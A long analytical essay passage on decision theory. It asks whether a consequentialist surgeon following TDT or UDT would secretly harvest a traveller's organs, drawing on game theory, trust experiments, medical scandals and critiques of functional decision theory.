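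What people can infer from a traveller's disappearance depends heavily on what they know about the surgeon's procedure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a suitable traveller arrives in one week out of 100, and that in one week out of 10,000 a traveller vanishes for some innocent reason just as five transplant patients recover. Two people have the same evidence, that a traveller has vanished and five patients have recovered. The one who knows that the surgeon always harvests will think a killing is about 100 times more likely than a coincidence. The one who believes that only one surgeon in a million would harvest will think a coincidence is 10,000 times more likely than a killing.

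So the commenter is right about people who know how the surgeon decides and can also see the recoveries and the disappearance. But she could hide the evidence. The five patients might be in five different cities, each with forged papers saying the organ came from a road accident victim, while the traveller's family believe he drowned at sea. Then even someone who knew exactly how she reasoned couldn't tell that she had killed this man. That person would still be afraid to go to her hospital, and orthonormal's argument was about this kind of fear.

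The commenter could add that patients who know that surgeons would harvest, and that suitable travellers turn up fifty times a year, can conclude without a leak or an insurer's statistics that about fifty travellers a year die this way. So if the critic stipulates that nobody will know *by any means* that such killings happen, he also stipulates that nobody can infer how surgeons decide, unless patients don't know that the opportunities arise.

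He can stipulate that. Then *q* is zero, and the commenter's conclusion follows. A consequentialist surgeon who is certain that nobody will deduce what she has done should harvest, under both TDT and CDT. orthonormal's argument does not refute this version of the case, but it does show that the original clause, which covers only one disappearance, is too weak to establish this version.

### One step ahead of the patients

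Another reader tried to derive the verdict "harvest" without assuming any extra secrecy. The reader argued that a surgeon who follows TDT can deduce that people will deduce that TDT wouldn't endorse the killing. Patients will therefore feel safe, so the surgeon can kill the traveller without frightening anybody.

There are four combinations of what the surgeons do and what patients expect. With fifty opportunities and 2,000 deaths from fear, the number of deaths a year in each is:

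| | Patients expect surgeons to refrain | Patients expect surgeons to harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons refrain | 250 | 2,250 |
| Surgeons harvest | 50 | 2,050 |

The proposal aims for a total of 50, but if patients can follow the surgeons' reasoning perfectly, the only possible totals are 250 and 2,050. A surgeon who adds the extra step is again trying to exploit trust that depends on her not harvesting organs secretly, and patients who follow her reasoning to the end will foresee it.

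A reply in the thread compared this to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma against someone who cooperates only if he predicts that you will. You can't assume that you have thought the matter through "one more time than the other guy." Adding a third or fourth step doesn't help either. However long the surgeon goes on, her reasoning has to stop at one of two answers, and the patients' expectation depends on where it stops. (Someone else in the thread was reminded of Vizzini in *The Princess Bride*, who tries to locate a poisoned cup by reasoning about what his opponent knows that he knows.)

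Sometimes, though, the surgeon really does think one step further than the patients. Suppose that 95 patients in 100 read only the first half of the argument and conclude that TDT protects travellers, while the other five realise that a cleverer surgeon would harvest. If deaths again rise in proportion to the share of patients who expect harvesting, *q* is 0.05 and harvesting saves a net 100 lives a year. Second-guessing works here because most patients don't follow the surgeon's reasoning, which the formula already allows for, but it fails against patients who do.

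Should the surgeon then plan to harvest whenever she can fool people? One participant thought TDT already worked this way, requiring cooperation only with those you can't trick. Omega, the perfect predictor in LessWrong's versions of Newcomb's problem, would foresee your defection, but you may be able to trick ordinary people. Vladimir Nesov replied that intending to trick people can itself be a mistake. If the people you would otherwise have fooled respond to that intention, they have a reason to defect first, and both you and they do worse.

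Reading an intention may be much easier than predicting an act. A patient might have no idea whether the surgeon would kill him to save a particular five patients, given a particular chance of concealment, but still gather from how she talks about rules and exceptions that she would do anything she was sure nobody could trace. Suppose he can't predict her individual decisions, so *q* looks like zero when she considers one opportunity at a time. If planning to harvest whenever patients can't predict her decision makes them 15 percentage points more likely to expect harvesting, the true *q* is 0.15 and the plan causes a net loss of 100 lives a year.

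The first participant accepted that tricking people could be a bad idea but denied that TDT always implies this. Both claims seem right. Patients who couldn't detect even the surgeon's general intention would give the surgeon no reason to refrain, just as an opponent who defects whatever you do gives you no reason to cooperate. Nesov also thought that TDT is poorly equipped to settle such cases, because they depend on how an agent should draw the causal graph, and the theory takes the graph as given.

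### Agents who are partly readable

One reader, who saw a resemblance between TDT and Kant's ethics, suggested that unless agents are completely transparent to each other, a rational agent should endorse TDT in public, follow it most of the time, and deviate whenever she can get away with it. The philosopher David Gauthier addressed the same temptation to deviate in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he argued that self-interested people have reason to be moral.

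Gauthier contrasted two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever serves her interests best, given what others do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, even when she could do better by cheating them, and refuses to cooperate with the rest. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would find each other and prosper. Gauthier assumed only that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. In Koons's (1994) formulation, people are more likely to take me for a constrained maximiser if I am one. Similarly, the surgeon's *q* is greater than zero if patients are more likely to expect harvesting when her procedure would output it.

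To see how translucent people have to be, suppose two strangers meet once. Each gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 1. Let *c* be the share of the population who are constrained maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, there is a probability *m* that they recognise each other and cooperate. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward maximiser, there is a probability *e* that she misjudges him and he exploits her. Otherwise, neither side cooperates.

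Everyone can therefore count on 1/3, plus or minus what recognition and mistakes bring:

- constrained maximiser: 1/3 + *cm* × 1/3 − (1 − *c*)*e* × 1/3
- straightforward maximiser: 1/3 + *ce* × 2/3

The constrained maximiser gains 1/3 from successful cooperation and loses 1/3 when someone exploits her. The straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 from each victim. Subtracting 1/3 from both lines and multiplying by 3, constrained maximisation pays better if *cm* − (1 − *c*)*e* > 2*ce*. Collecting the terms in *e* gives *cm* > (1 + *c*)*e*, or:

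*m*/*e* > (*c* + 1)/*c*

If the two kinds are equally common, *c* is 1/2 and the ratio has to exceed 3. If constrained maximisers cooperate with each other 60 times in 100 and fall victim to a cheat 20 times in 100, both kinds average 0.4. If they fall victim only 10 times in 100, constrained maximisers average about 0.417 and cheats about 0.367. The ratio has to exceed 11 where only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, and it has to exceed 2 even where almost everyone is one. If nobody can tell the two kinds apart, constrained maximisers can't cooperate with each other more often than they would with a cheat, so the ratio is at most 1 and cheats do better.

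Gauthier's agents therefore face the same kind of test as the surgeon. Being somewhat readable isn't enough, and how readable they must be depends on the payoffs. But they gain from being readable, because other people won't cooperate with them otherwise. One of orthonormal's readers made a similar point about TDT, which lets agents cooperate only because each knows how the other thinks.

Whether surgeons should want to be unreadable depends on how much patients trust doctors by default. If patients do trust them, 50 people die a year when unreadable surgeons harvest, compared with 250 when perfectly readable surgeons refrain. By a count of lives, the surgeons should then prefer to be unreadable. But if 90% of patients would fear an unreadable surgeon, harvesting leads to 1,850 deaths, and the surgeons should want patients to see that they refrain.

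Gauthier also had to justify the step from having a disposition to acting on it. Being someone who keeps her word may benefit an agent, but that doesn't explain why she should keep it when breaking it would benefit her more. Eggleston (2017), in *Decision Theory*, gives Gauthier's answer that if it is rational to be disposed to comply with a rule, then it is rational to do what the rule requires, even if this leaves the agent worse off. Eggleston calls this principle highly unorthodox, since on the standard view an act is rational only if it best advances the agent's interests, and he notes that Gauthier later revised his views on decision theory substantially. A surgeon who follows TDT doesn't take this step, because she compares the possible outputs of her procedure today rather than honouring a disposition she adopted earlier.

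The derivation above also assumes that one person chooses a disposition while the rest of the population stays the same. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case therefore fails as an account of strategic choice, because it may apply only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers who aren't rational actors themselves. If everybody makes the same choice for the same reasons, *c* is no longer fixed. Each person gets 1/3 + *m*/3 if all choose constraint, and 1/3 if all choose to be straightforward. Constraint is then better for any *m* above zero, and the demanding ratio no longer applies. Under TDT, people whose reasoning is similar enough can use this calculation, whereas under CDT each of them must treat the others' choices as settled.

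Game theorists have since studied translucency without Gauthier's two dispositions. Standard game theory assumes that players are opaque, so if one of them changes strategy, the others don't change theirs. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, let a player believe that if she switched, the other player would switch too, and they show that translucent players may achieve much more efficient outcomes than opaque ones. *Translucent Players* (2016) gives a simple example in which the other player detects a switch with probability α and then changes strategy himself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma with Aomame, suppose both players intend to cooperate for $5 each. If she switches to defecting, she can expect 10 − 9α dollars, so she should cooperate if α is above 5/9. For surgeons whose patients trust them completely while they refrain, α corresponds to *q*, and they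 should refrain if it is above 0.1.

A player can detect a switch in ordinary ways. If the surgeon's manner changes once she has decided to harvest, and patients notice in time to stay away, their fear is an effect of her decision, and CDT counts it too. The critic can remove that effect by stipulating that her manner doesn't change, which leaves only the fear of patients who have never seen her but have worked out how she decides.

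Halpern and Pass also work out which strategies remain possible when each player believes that the others would still be rational if she switched strategies, believes that they believe the same about everyone else, and so on. If the patients in the worked example cared only about their chances of survival, they would fail this condition, because avoiding care is more dangerous to them than the surgeons are. A surgeon who believed they were rational would expect them to keep their appointments no matter how well they could infer how she decides.

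## Can people in fact tell how others decide?

In the worked example, surgeons who follow TDT should refrain if *q* is above 0.1, a threshold that assumes 2,000 people a year would die if all patients expected harvesting. Neither figure comes from real hospitals. To estimate *q*, we need to know how well people can infer an undisclosed disposition. The number of deaths depends on what people do once they expect their doctors to harm them, however they came to expect it. Most research on trust and moral dilemmas tells participants how someone thinks, so it can't show whether they would have inferred it themselves.

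### What people give away

Nate Soares (2014), in *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, argued that people constantly leak information about how they decide, through channels they don't control. Others form an impression of us almost at once, and they read our posture, tone of voice and small facial expressions that we can't easily suppress. Soares thinks these impressions are accurate enough for problems like Newcomb's to arise in ordinary life, even though they are often wrong and con men often seem trustworthy.

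He gives the example of a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whether she then acts boldly or timidly. One who comes across as shy gets nothing if she acts timidly and loses the equivalent of $10 if she acts boldly, because the interviewer laughs at her. Once she is in the room, acting timidly is never worse and may be $10 better. But candidates who know they will be timid come across as shy, while those who know they will be bold come across as confident. A candidate who follows CDT in the interview therefore doesn't get the job. She reasons like the surgeon who notes that harvesting saves four more lives whatever the patients already believe.

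The example works only if the candidate would have looked different had she been going to act differently. Soares includes this condition in his definition of a Newcomblike problem. A commenter insisted on it because requiring only a correlation between signals and choices would also include cases like the vitamin one, where you either have the gene or don't, whatever you decide.

Another commenter doubted that the condition holds as often as Soares supposes, citing Parfit's hitchhiker. In that case, a driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if he can tell from the man's face that the man will pay once they reach town. If someone in town then gives the man an argument for not paying that he had never considered, he could act on it even though his face in the desert gave no hint of it. A surgeon who has never thought about secret harvesting is in a similar position. She has no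 view to reveal until the traveller arrives, so patients would have to judge from her manner how she would respond to an argument she hasn't heard yet.

Soares's own evidence is anecdotal and mostly about people who deal with each other repeatedly. At Google, he pitched the same project differently to each team lead, depending on what he thought would appeal to them. He also knows two unreliable people who can't hold down jobs and blame bad luck. But coworkers can observe someone's reliability every week, while a surgeon might go her whole career without revealing that she would kill a traveller. Soares also grants that people often know how you decide but don't use that knowledge in a way that affects you enough to matter.

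### Half an hour with a stranger

In 1993, Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested whether people can predict if someone they have just met will cooperate. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes the experiment and reports an attempt to replicate it. In the original experiment, 99 participants met in groups of three strangers and talked for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Two cooperators got $2 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got $3 and the other got nothing. Each participant predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were right more often than chance. Anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative, just as a surgeon who planned to harvest organs would have a reason to seem safe.

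Sparks and colleagues measured accuracy with an odds ratio: the odds that a participant predicts cooperation when the partner cooperates, divided by the odds that they predict it when the partner defects. A ratio of 1 means that predictions are no better than chance. The ratio was 0.90 in their first study (60 participants), 2.19 in their second (84) and 4.00 in their third (158). When they pooled these results with the original experiment and two earlier replications, the ratio was also 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

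The results of the six studies differ by more than chance would explain, so the pooled ratio is a rough average. The study with the ratio of 4.00 was the only one in which players found out what their partners had chosen, which makes it a poor model of a secret killing. Without that study, the pooled ratio is 1.99.

It isn't clear whether knowing someone beforehand helps people predict that person's choices. In one of the earlier replications, the few participants who already knew each other predicted every choice correctly. In the first new study, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance. A patient who has seen the same doctor for years may therefore have less of an advantage in predicting the doctor's choices than he thinks.

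To compare these results with the worked example, treat a prediction that a partner will defect as the counterpart of expecting a surgeon to harvest. If participants were equally good at recognising cooperators and defectors, a ratio of 2.19 would mean that they were right about 60 times in 100. That is a *q* of 0.19, almost twice the threshold. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to a *q* of 0.07 and 0.31, so even in the laboratory the answer could fall on either side of 0.1. (Participants actually predicted cooperation too often, so this conversion is only approximate.)

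The same odds ratio gives a much smaller *q* when suspicion is rare. The table below keeps the ratio at 2.19 and varies how many patients would suspect surgeons who refrain. As before, deaths from avoiding care rise in proportion to the share of patients who expect harvesting, up to 2,000.

| Share who expect harvesting if surgeons refrain (*r*) | Share who expect it if surgeons harvest (*h*) | *q* | Net lives saved a year by harvesting |
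|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.593 | 0.193 | −186 |
| 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.095 | +9 |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.012 | +177 |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic, because hardly anyone goes for a check-up wondering whether the surgeon will kill them for their organs, whereas someone about to play a prisoner's dilemma naturally wonders whether their partner will defect. In that row, patients are more than twice as likely to expect harvesting if surgeons harvest than if they refrain, but 98 in 100 still don't expect it. Refraining would save more lives only if fear of harvesting could cause about 17,000 deaths a year instead of 2,000.

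Patients' predictions may also be less accurate than an odds ratio of 2.19 would suggest. Sparks and colleagues note that predictions seem less accurate when the game comes as a surprise or when people see only images or video of the person they are judging. Most people deciding whether to go to a hospital have never met its surgeons. Those who have met them probably talked about something other than organ harvesting.

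We also should not take *q* directly from these experiments, because some of the accuracy could come from traits that correlate with people's decisions but don't depend on them. Suppose that economics students defect more often than others, and that strangers can tell who studies economics. Predictions based on this would beat chance, but strangers would misjudge an economics student who was going to cooperate, because she would look just like other economics students. Her decision would make no difference to what they expected, so this kind of accuracy would not count towards *q*.

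The participants were also picking out defectors from a mix of defectors and cooperators. If all the surgeons in a country reason alike, a patient can't compare them with surgeons who reason differently, and may take whatever their faces reveal to be normal for surgeons.

### Trust in people who would sacrifice one for five

If patients did know how the surgeon thinks, they would probably trust her less. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, told participants how another person had answered the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a trolley from killing five workers is to push a large stranger into its path. Participants then played a trust game in which they could send that person some or all of a small sum. The experimenters multiplied the amount sent, and the recipient decided how much to return. In a version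 with real money and 144 participants, they sent 59% of the sum to someone who had said pushing the man was wrong, and 40% to someone who had said it was right.

The participants inferred trustworthiness, but the experimenters told them the moral outlook, so the result is not evidence about *q*. It does bear on the harm that would follow exposure, though the stakes were cents rather than lives.

How much trust a person loses depends on how the victim dies. In a larger study with 740 participants, Everett and colleagues gave some people the footbridge dilemma and others the switch case, in which turning the trolley on to a side track will kill one worker. In the footbridge group, 70% preferred a partner who wouldn't push the man, while 64% of the switch group preferred a partner who would turn the trolley. The transplant case is closer to the footbridge, since the surgeon needs the traveller's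 body to save the five.

Trust also depends on respect for the victim's wishes. In another of the experiments, a wounded soldier is trapped, and the enemy will torture him to death unless his commander kills him first. Participants placed more trust in people who would do what the soldier asked, whether he begged to die or to live. Nobody asks the secret surgeon's traveller what he wants, and the young man in Thomson's version refuses.

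FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the study. But Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, found that trust depended much more on the participants' own views. They analysed the answers of 930 people who read their partners' responses to variants of one dilemma and then played trust games with them. Both those who would sacrifice one person for several and those who would refuse trusted partners who agreed with them. In a country of utilitarians, patients might keep their appointments even after learning what their surgeons were doing, as the calm patients in the worked example would.

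People's answers to a dilemma can also make others distrust them in unrelated matters. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma...* (Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, 2018) used a variant of the footbridge in which a switch drops the stranger through a trapdoor. Participants sent money to 69.2% of partners who rejected the sacrifice and 57.7% of those who accepted it. The paper's regression puts the gap at 21 percentage points, so its exact size is doubtful. But partners who rejected the sacrifice returned 33.2% of what they received, and those who accepted it returned 34.4%, which is not a significant difference.

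Patients who learned that a surgeon would harvest organs would be right to think she might kill them. On this evidence, they might also wrongly expect her to be careless with their money or their secrets, and avoid her even for conditions that put them in no danger. That would add to the deaths of patients who avoid treatment out of fear. But Everett and colleagues point out that people may want different things from a friend than from a doctor or a lawyer, so a game between strangers may be a poor guide to how patients choose a surgeon.

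*The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* comes closer to *q* because participants had to guess a person's moral outlook without being told it. They expected a warm person to refuse to sacrifice one for many, and a competent person to accept it. The finding doesn't show whether such guesses are correct. If patients think of surgeons as competent, and so suspect them of being utilitarians, they will do so however the surgeons actually reason. *h* and *r* then rise together, and *q* may not change.

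Even a correct guess about someone's moral outlook may not reveal what they would do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas with their behaviour in a real dilemma involving mice. In a reply to critics, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) report that the answers didn't predict the behaviour, although the study had an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio as low as 1.74. In a second group, the answers did predict what people said they would do in a hypothetical version of the mouse dilemma. If surgeons are similar, a patient who has read in surgeons' textbooks that harvesting is right should still be unsure whether a surgeon would do it.

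### After a medical scandal

Real scandals are better evidence about the deaths, since they show what people do when they stop trusting medicine. Organ donation in Germany fell after it emerged in 2012 that doctors at several transplant centres had falsified patients' records to move them up the waiting list. In 2025, American officials and newspapers reported that staff at an organ procurement organisation had continued preparing some patients for donation although they showed signs of consciousness. People responded by removing their names from donor registers.

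Frightened patients in the worked example avoid care and die, whereas in these two scandals people withdrew their consent to donate, and the likely victims were others waiting for organs. Surgeons who harvest travellers could cause the same reaction if the public came to expect the killings. Their fifty killings a year save 250 patients, but some of those patients, and many others on waiting lists, would otherwise depend on volunteers. If donations fell far enough, the surgeons would have fewer organs than before they began, even if everyone kept going for check-ups. The German figures may exaggerate the public's role in the fall in donations, because donation also depends on hospitals identifying and reporting possible donors.

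The Tuskegee study is a closer parallel to deaths from avoiding care. For decades, US government doctors observed black men with syphilis without treating them, even after an effective treatment became available. Alsan and Wanamaker (2018), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, compared older black men with other groups, before and after the press exposed the study and at different distances from its victims. They found that the disclosure was associated with greater mistrust of doctors, fewer medical visits and higher mortality among older black men.

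This supports the step in orthonormal's argument where fear of doctors leads to deaths. It also makes the patients in the worked example look less odd, since people apparently do avoid doctors even when this harms their health and they are unlikely to suffer what the victims suffered. But the size of the effect can't simply replace the 2,000 deaths, because the men had reason to see the study as part of a longer history of mistreatment, whereas the surgeon's traveller could be anybody.

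In all three scandals, people reacted to conduct that someone had disclosed, rather than inferring from doctors' manner or reasoning what they would do in secret. Tuskegee suggests that the public can overlook even published evidence. The doctors published papers about the study in medical journals while it was running, but the changes that Alsan and Wanamaker measured followed the newspaper reports. Similarly, patients who could read the surgeons' textbooks may not learn what they say until a journalist reports it.

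### Estimating *q* for surgeons

None of these experiments tests whether people can detect a rare, hidden disposition in someone who may never have had a chance to act on it. The prisoner's dilemma studies come closest, and they suggest that *q* might reach 0.19 when people have up to half an hour to study someone whose choice they know they will have to predict. For a lone surgeon who has told nobody about her views, the low level of suspicion in the bottom row of the table suggests a *q* nearer 0.01, although even that estimate relies on an odds ratio from the laboratory.

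People could find it much easier to tell how a whole profession decides, because the profession shares a culture with its patients and a warning about it could spread widely. Its *q* might therefore be well above 0.1. But neither the experiments nor the scandals test this argument about how ideas spread.

Researchers could partly test this by asking surgeons in confidence whether they would ever harvest a traveller's organs, letting patients talk to them about their work, and seeing how well the patients guessed the answers. Accurate guesses would show that patients can tell surgeons apart. But the test would not measure *q*, which is how much patients' expectations would differ if every surgeon's reasoning led to the opposite answer. The surgeons would also have to answer honestly, and those who would kill in secret have the most reason to lie.

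## Would an updateless theory refuse even then?

A surgeon who follows TDT will harvest once she has good evidence that *q* is close to zero. In the fifth footnote to *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, orthonormal adds that a surgeon who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) would still refuse, for the sake of other worlds where people suspect doctors of being too clever for anyone to see through. The footnote doesn't explain further, so the argument has to come from UDT itself.

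### Choosing before looking

Wei Dai proposed the theory in a LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He describes an agent as a program that takes all its memories and sensations as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that may run the agent in several places. The agent works out how the larger program would unfold for each possible output, and picks the output with the best expected result. If it doesn't know which world it is in, it weighs the possible worlds by their probabilities. So far this is much like TDT.

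The theories differ in how they handle observations. An agent normally updates on what it observes. It drops the possibilities that the observation rules out, raises the probabilities of the rest, and then chooses using the new probabilities. Dai's agent keeps its original probabilities, and an observation only determines which of its outputs it is now choosing.

The agent still responds to evidence, but it judges its plan for doing so by its starting probabilities. Dai imagines an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent has to state the probability of red before each draw, and it scores points for accuracy. The best plan, judged before the first draw, is to say 1/2 at first and then 4/9 if the first ball is red, as an ordinary updating agent would.

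A plan like this, which assigns an act to every possible observation, is called a policy. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that agents who choose policies outperform agents who update whenever the two would act differently, because a policy-chooser can always choose to act exactly as an updater would, but the reverse is not always possible. They credit the idea to Dai, although in his original post the agent chooses an output only for the input it has received. In a comment below the post, the agent instead looks up its input in a giant table that its creator would have filled with the best output for every case.

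### Paying after the coin has landed

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had posed on LessWrong. Omega, the reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

An agent who updates on the coin sees only a loss of $100 and keeps the money. One who follows UDT decides using the even odds that held before the toss. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent who pays on heads ends up with nothing half the time and $10,100 the other half, an average of $5,050. An agent who refuses has $100 either way. So the UDT agent pays, even though it knows that the coin landed heads and that it will never receive the $10,000.

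With these payoffs, paying is the better policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor, as long as Omega is more than one percentage point likelier to predict payment from an agent who would pay than from one who wouldn't. This difference in probability corresponds to *q*.

Until now it hasn't mattered whether the surgeon follows TDT or FDT, but here it does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT, an observation leaves the agent's probabilities alone and changes only which output of her procedure she is choosing, as in Dai's post. The formula covers single acts, but in two footnotes they say that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only in problems with several agents. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* also treats the choice of a policy as the fuller form of FDT. In both versions the agent keeps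 her original probabilities, so the points below about a surgeon who follows UDT also apply to one who follows FDT.

### The surgeon who knows she is unreadable

Suppose the surgeons in the worked example commission a confidential survey of how well patients can infer their decisions. Before the survey, they think they are equally likely to live in an opaque country, where *q* is 0.01, or a readable one, where *q* is 0.39, so their expected *q* is 0.2. The survey then shows conclusively that their country is opaque.

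Surgeons who follow TDT use the new figure, which implies that harvesting saves a net 180 lives a year, so they harvest. Surgeons who follow UDT have read the same survey and believe it, but they still use the old average, which implies that harvesting loses a net 200 lives a year, so they refuse.

This argument is too quick because it covers only a policy of harvesting at every opportunity. The surgeons could instead harvest only when they are sure that nobody can infer it. They would then harvest in the opaque country and refrain in the readable one, which looks like a gain of 180 lives in the first and no loss in the second.

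But patients in the readable country are good at working out how surgeons decide, and they may learn from the textbooks that surgeons harvest whenever they feel sure of going undetected. They wouldn't have seen the confidential survey, so they couldn't tell whether their own surgeons felt sure. Like the people in orthonormal's footnote, they would suspect doctors of having an advantage. They would be mistaken, since their surgeons know that patients can work out how they decide and therefore don't harvest, but they would avoid hospitals anyway.

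The table shows the net lives saved a year by each policy, compared with never harvesting:

| Policy | Opaque country | Readable country | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest at every opportunity | +180 | −580 | −200 |
| Harvest only when sure, if readable patients can't tell whether the clause applies to them | +180 | −780 | −300 |
| Harvest only when sure, if readable patients know that it doesn't apply to them | +180 | 0 | +90 |

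If patients can't tell whether the clause applies, and it frightens them as much as constant harvesting would, then it does more harm than harvesting at every opportunity, because it causes the same fear in the readable country without providing any organs there. If they can tell, patients in the readable country have nothing to fear, and surgeons who follow UDT should harvest in the opaque one. With even odds, the clause does as much good as harm when it makes patients in the readable country nine percentage points more likely to expect harvesting. The footnote's conclusion therefore holds only if patients can follow the surgeons' reasoning but can't tell how confident their own surgeons are. This is plausible because a rule is easier to discover than someone's private evidence about whether it applies.

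The refusal also depends on the starting odds. If surgeons who follow UDT had thought from the beginning that their country was 90% likely to be opaque, they would harvest. The average *q* would be 0.048, and harvesting at every opportunity would save 104 lives a year on average. Even the clause would save 84, no matter how much readable patients misunderstood it.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same kind of reversal in a blackmail case. A blackmailer can start a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage to the agent unless she pays $1,000, but does so only after predicting that she would pay. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment nine times in 10,000, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. An agent who follows FDT then refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter and knowing that the prediction was wrong. If such errors happen more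 than once in 1,000 cases, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, and she pays.

So the phrase "would refuse nonetheless" in orthonormal's footnote is too strong. UDT leads to refusal only if patients could have inferred the policy in enough of the worlds that the surgeon took seriously at the start. A critic who wants her to harvest can stipulate that she never gave those worlds much weight. In Alicorn's version of the case, no one will ever suspect that the surgeon runs TDT, but it's unclear whether she found this out or was certain of it all along. If she found it out, she may still have to refuse, but if she was always certain, she harvests.

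"All along" has no obvious starting point for the surgeon. Dai writes about a program, whose designer can supply the starting probabilities, but the surgeon has no designer. She might start from what she believed before the survey, before medical school, or before she knew anything about how people judge one another, and each starting point could give a different average *q*. The low estimates for a lone surgeon come from evidence about how rarely patients suspect their doctors of murder, and it is unclear how much of that evidence she should set aside.

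### Five patients and an imaginary country

Suppose the odds do favour refusal. The surgeons know that their country is opaque, and that refusing there will lead to 180 more deaths a year than harvesting. They also know that refusing will reassure almost nobody, because the patients the policy was meant to reassure live in a readable country that, as far as anyone knows, doesn't exist. In the original argument, surgeons following TDT spared the traveller because living people would otherwise be afraid. Why should a surgeon here let the five patients in front of her die for the sake of people who might have existed?

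The philosopher Will MacAskill raises a similar objection to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, with a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

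According to FDT, you should take the left box. People with that policy nearly always find no bomb and save $100, and the one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning is too small to outweigh that. MacAskill thinks this verdict is absurd, because you can see the bomb. Under his proposed principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain of her situation and of each option's outcome should take the option with the highest payoff.

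The surgeon isn't quite certain of her payoffs, since a *q* of 0.01 still means twenty expected deaths from fear. But MacAskill says a similar principle could cover near-certainty, and her refusal is harder to defend than taking the left box in two ways. First, the person who burns in Bomb stood to gain from the policy, whereas the five patients die for a policy that would have benefited others. Second, someone whose policy is to take the left box will almost certainly never meet the bomb, but the surgeons had an even chance of living in the country where refusing leads to more deaths.

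*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives a case with less extreme odds. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes you only if he predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. His predictions are 99.9% accurate. You have been awake for thirty years. FDT implies that you should start cutting, because people with that policy are much more likely to wake up. The blogger replies that you are already awake, and nothing you do to your leg can make that any more likely.

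These cases depend on the distinction between a disposition that is good to have and an act that is rational to perform. The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, explains it in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Decision theorists have long accepted that being irrational can be beneficial. A man known to prefer ruin to paying hush money is a poor target for blackmail, so he is better off than someone who would pay. But if a blackmailer does approach him, and one dollar will save him from ruin, Schwarz thinks he would be insane not to pay it. He writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The critic can likewise say that living in a readable country isn't one of the surgeon's options.

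The Bentham's Bulldog critique concedes that something like FDT might describe the dispositions we should want to have. A medical school that didn't know whether its country was opaque might therefore do well to train surgeons who would never harvest. On this view, a surgeon with that training still acts irrationally when she lets the five die. Schwarz would instead get the useful behaviour by changing what the agent cares about. A man with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer even if he follows CDT, and a surgeon who cares enough about not killing will spare the traveller without considering other worlds. But this doesn't help the surgeon in the transplant case, who values every life equally and nothing else.

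### The case for keeping to the policy

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote before these critics, but their paper contains the main replies. In one of them, the surgeons have not yet read the survey and would sign a contract never to harvest, because on average it would save 300 lives a year compared with the clause that patients misunderstand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though you had. The critics accept that signing would be rational, but they can answer that a contract changes what the surgeon can do later. Without one she is free to harvest, and in the opaque country harvesting saves more lives.

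Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a rational agent should never expect new information to leave her worse off. Surgeons who follow TDT break this rule. Without the survey, they would use the average *q* of 0.2 and refrain. With it, they would harvest in the opaque country, and frightened patients in the readable one would stay away because their surgeons might be doing the same. TDT's followers should therefore burn the survey in public before anyone reads it, while surgeons who follow UDT can read it safely, since it won't change what they do. This is a real advantage for UDT but not a decisive one, because knowledge can hurt even someone who reasons well when other people respond to her having it.

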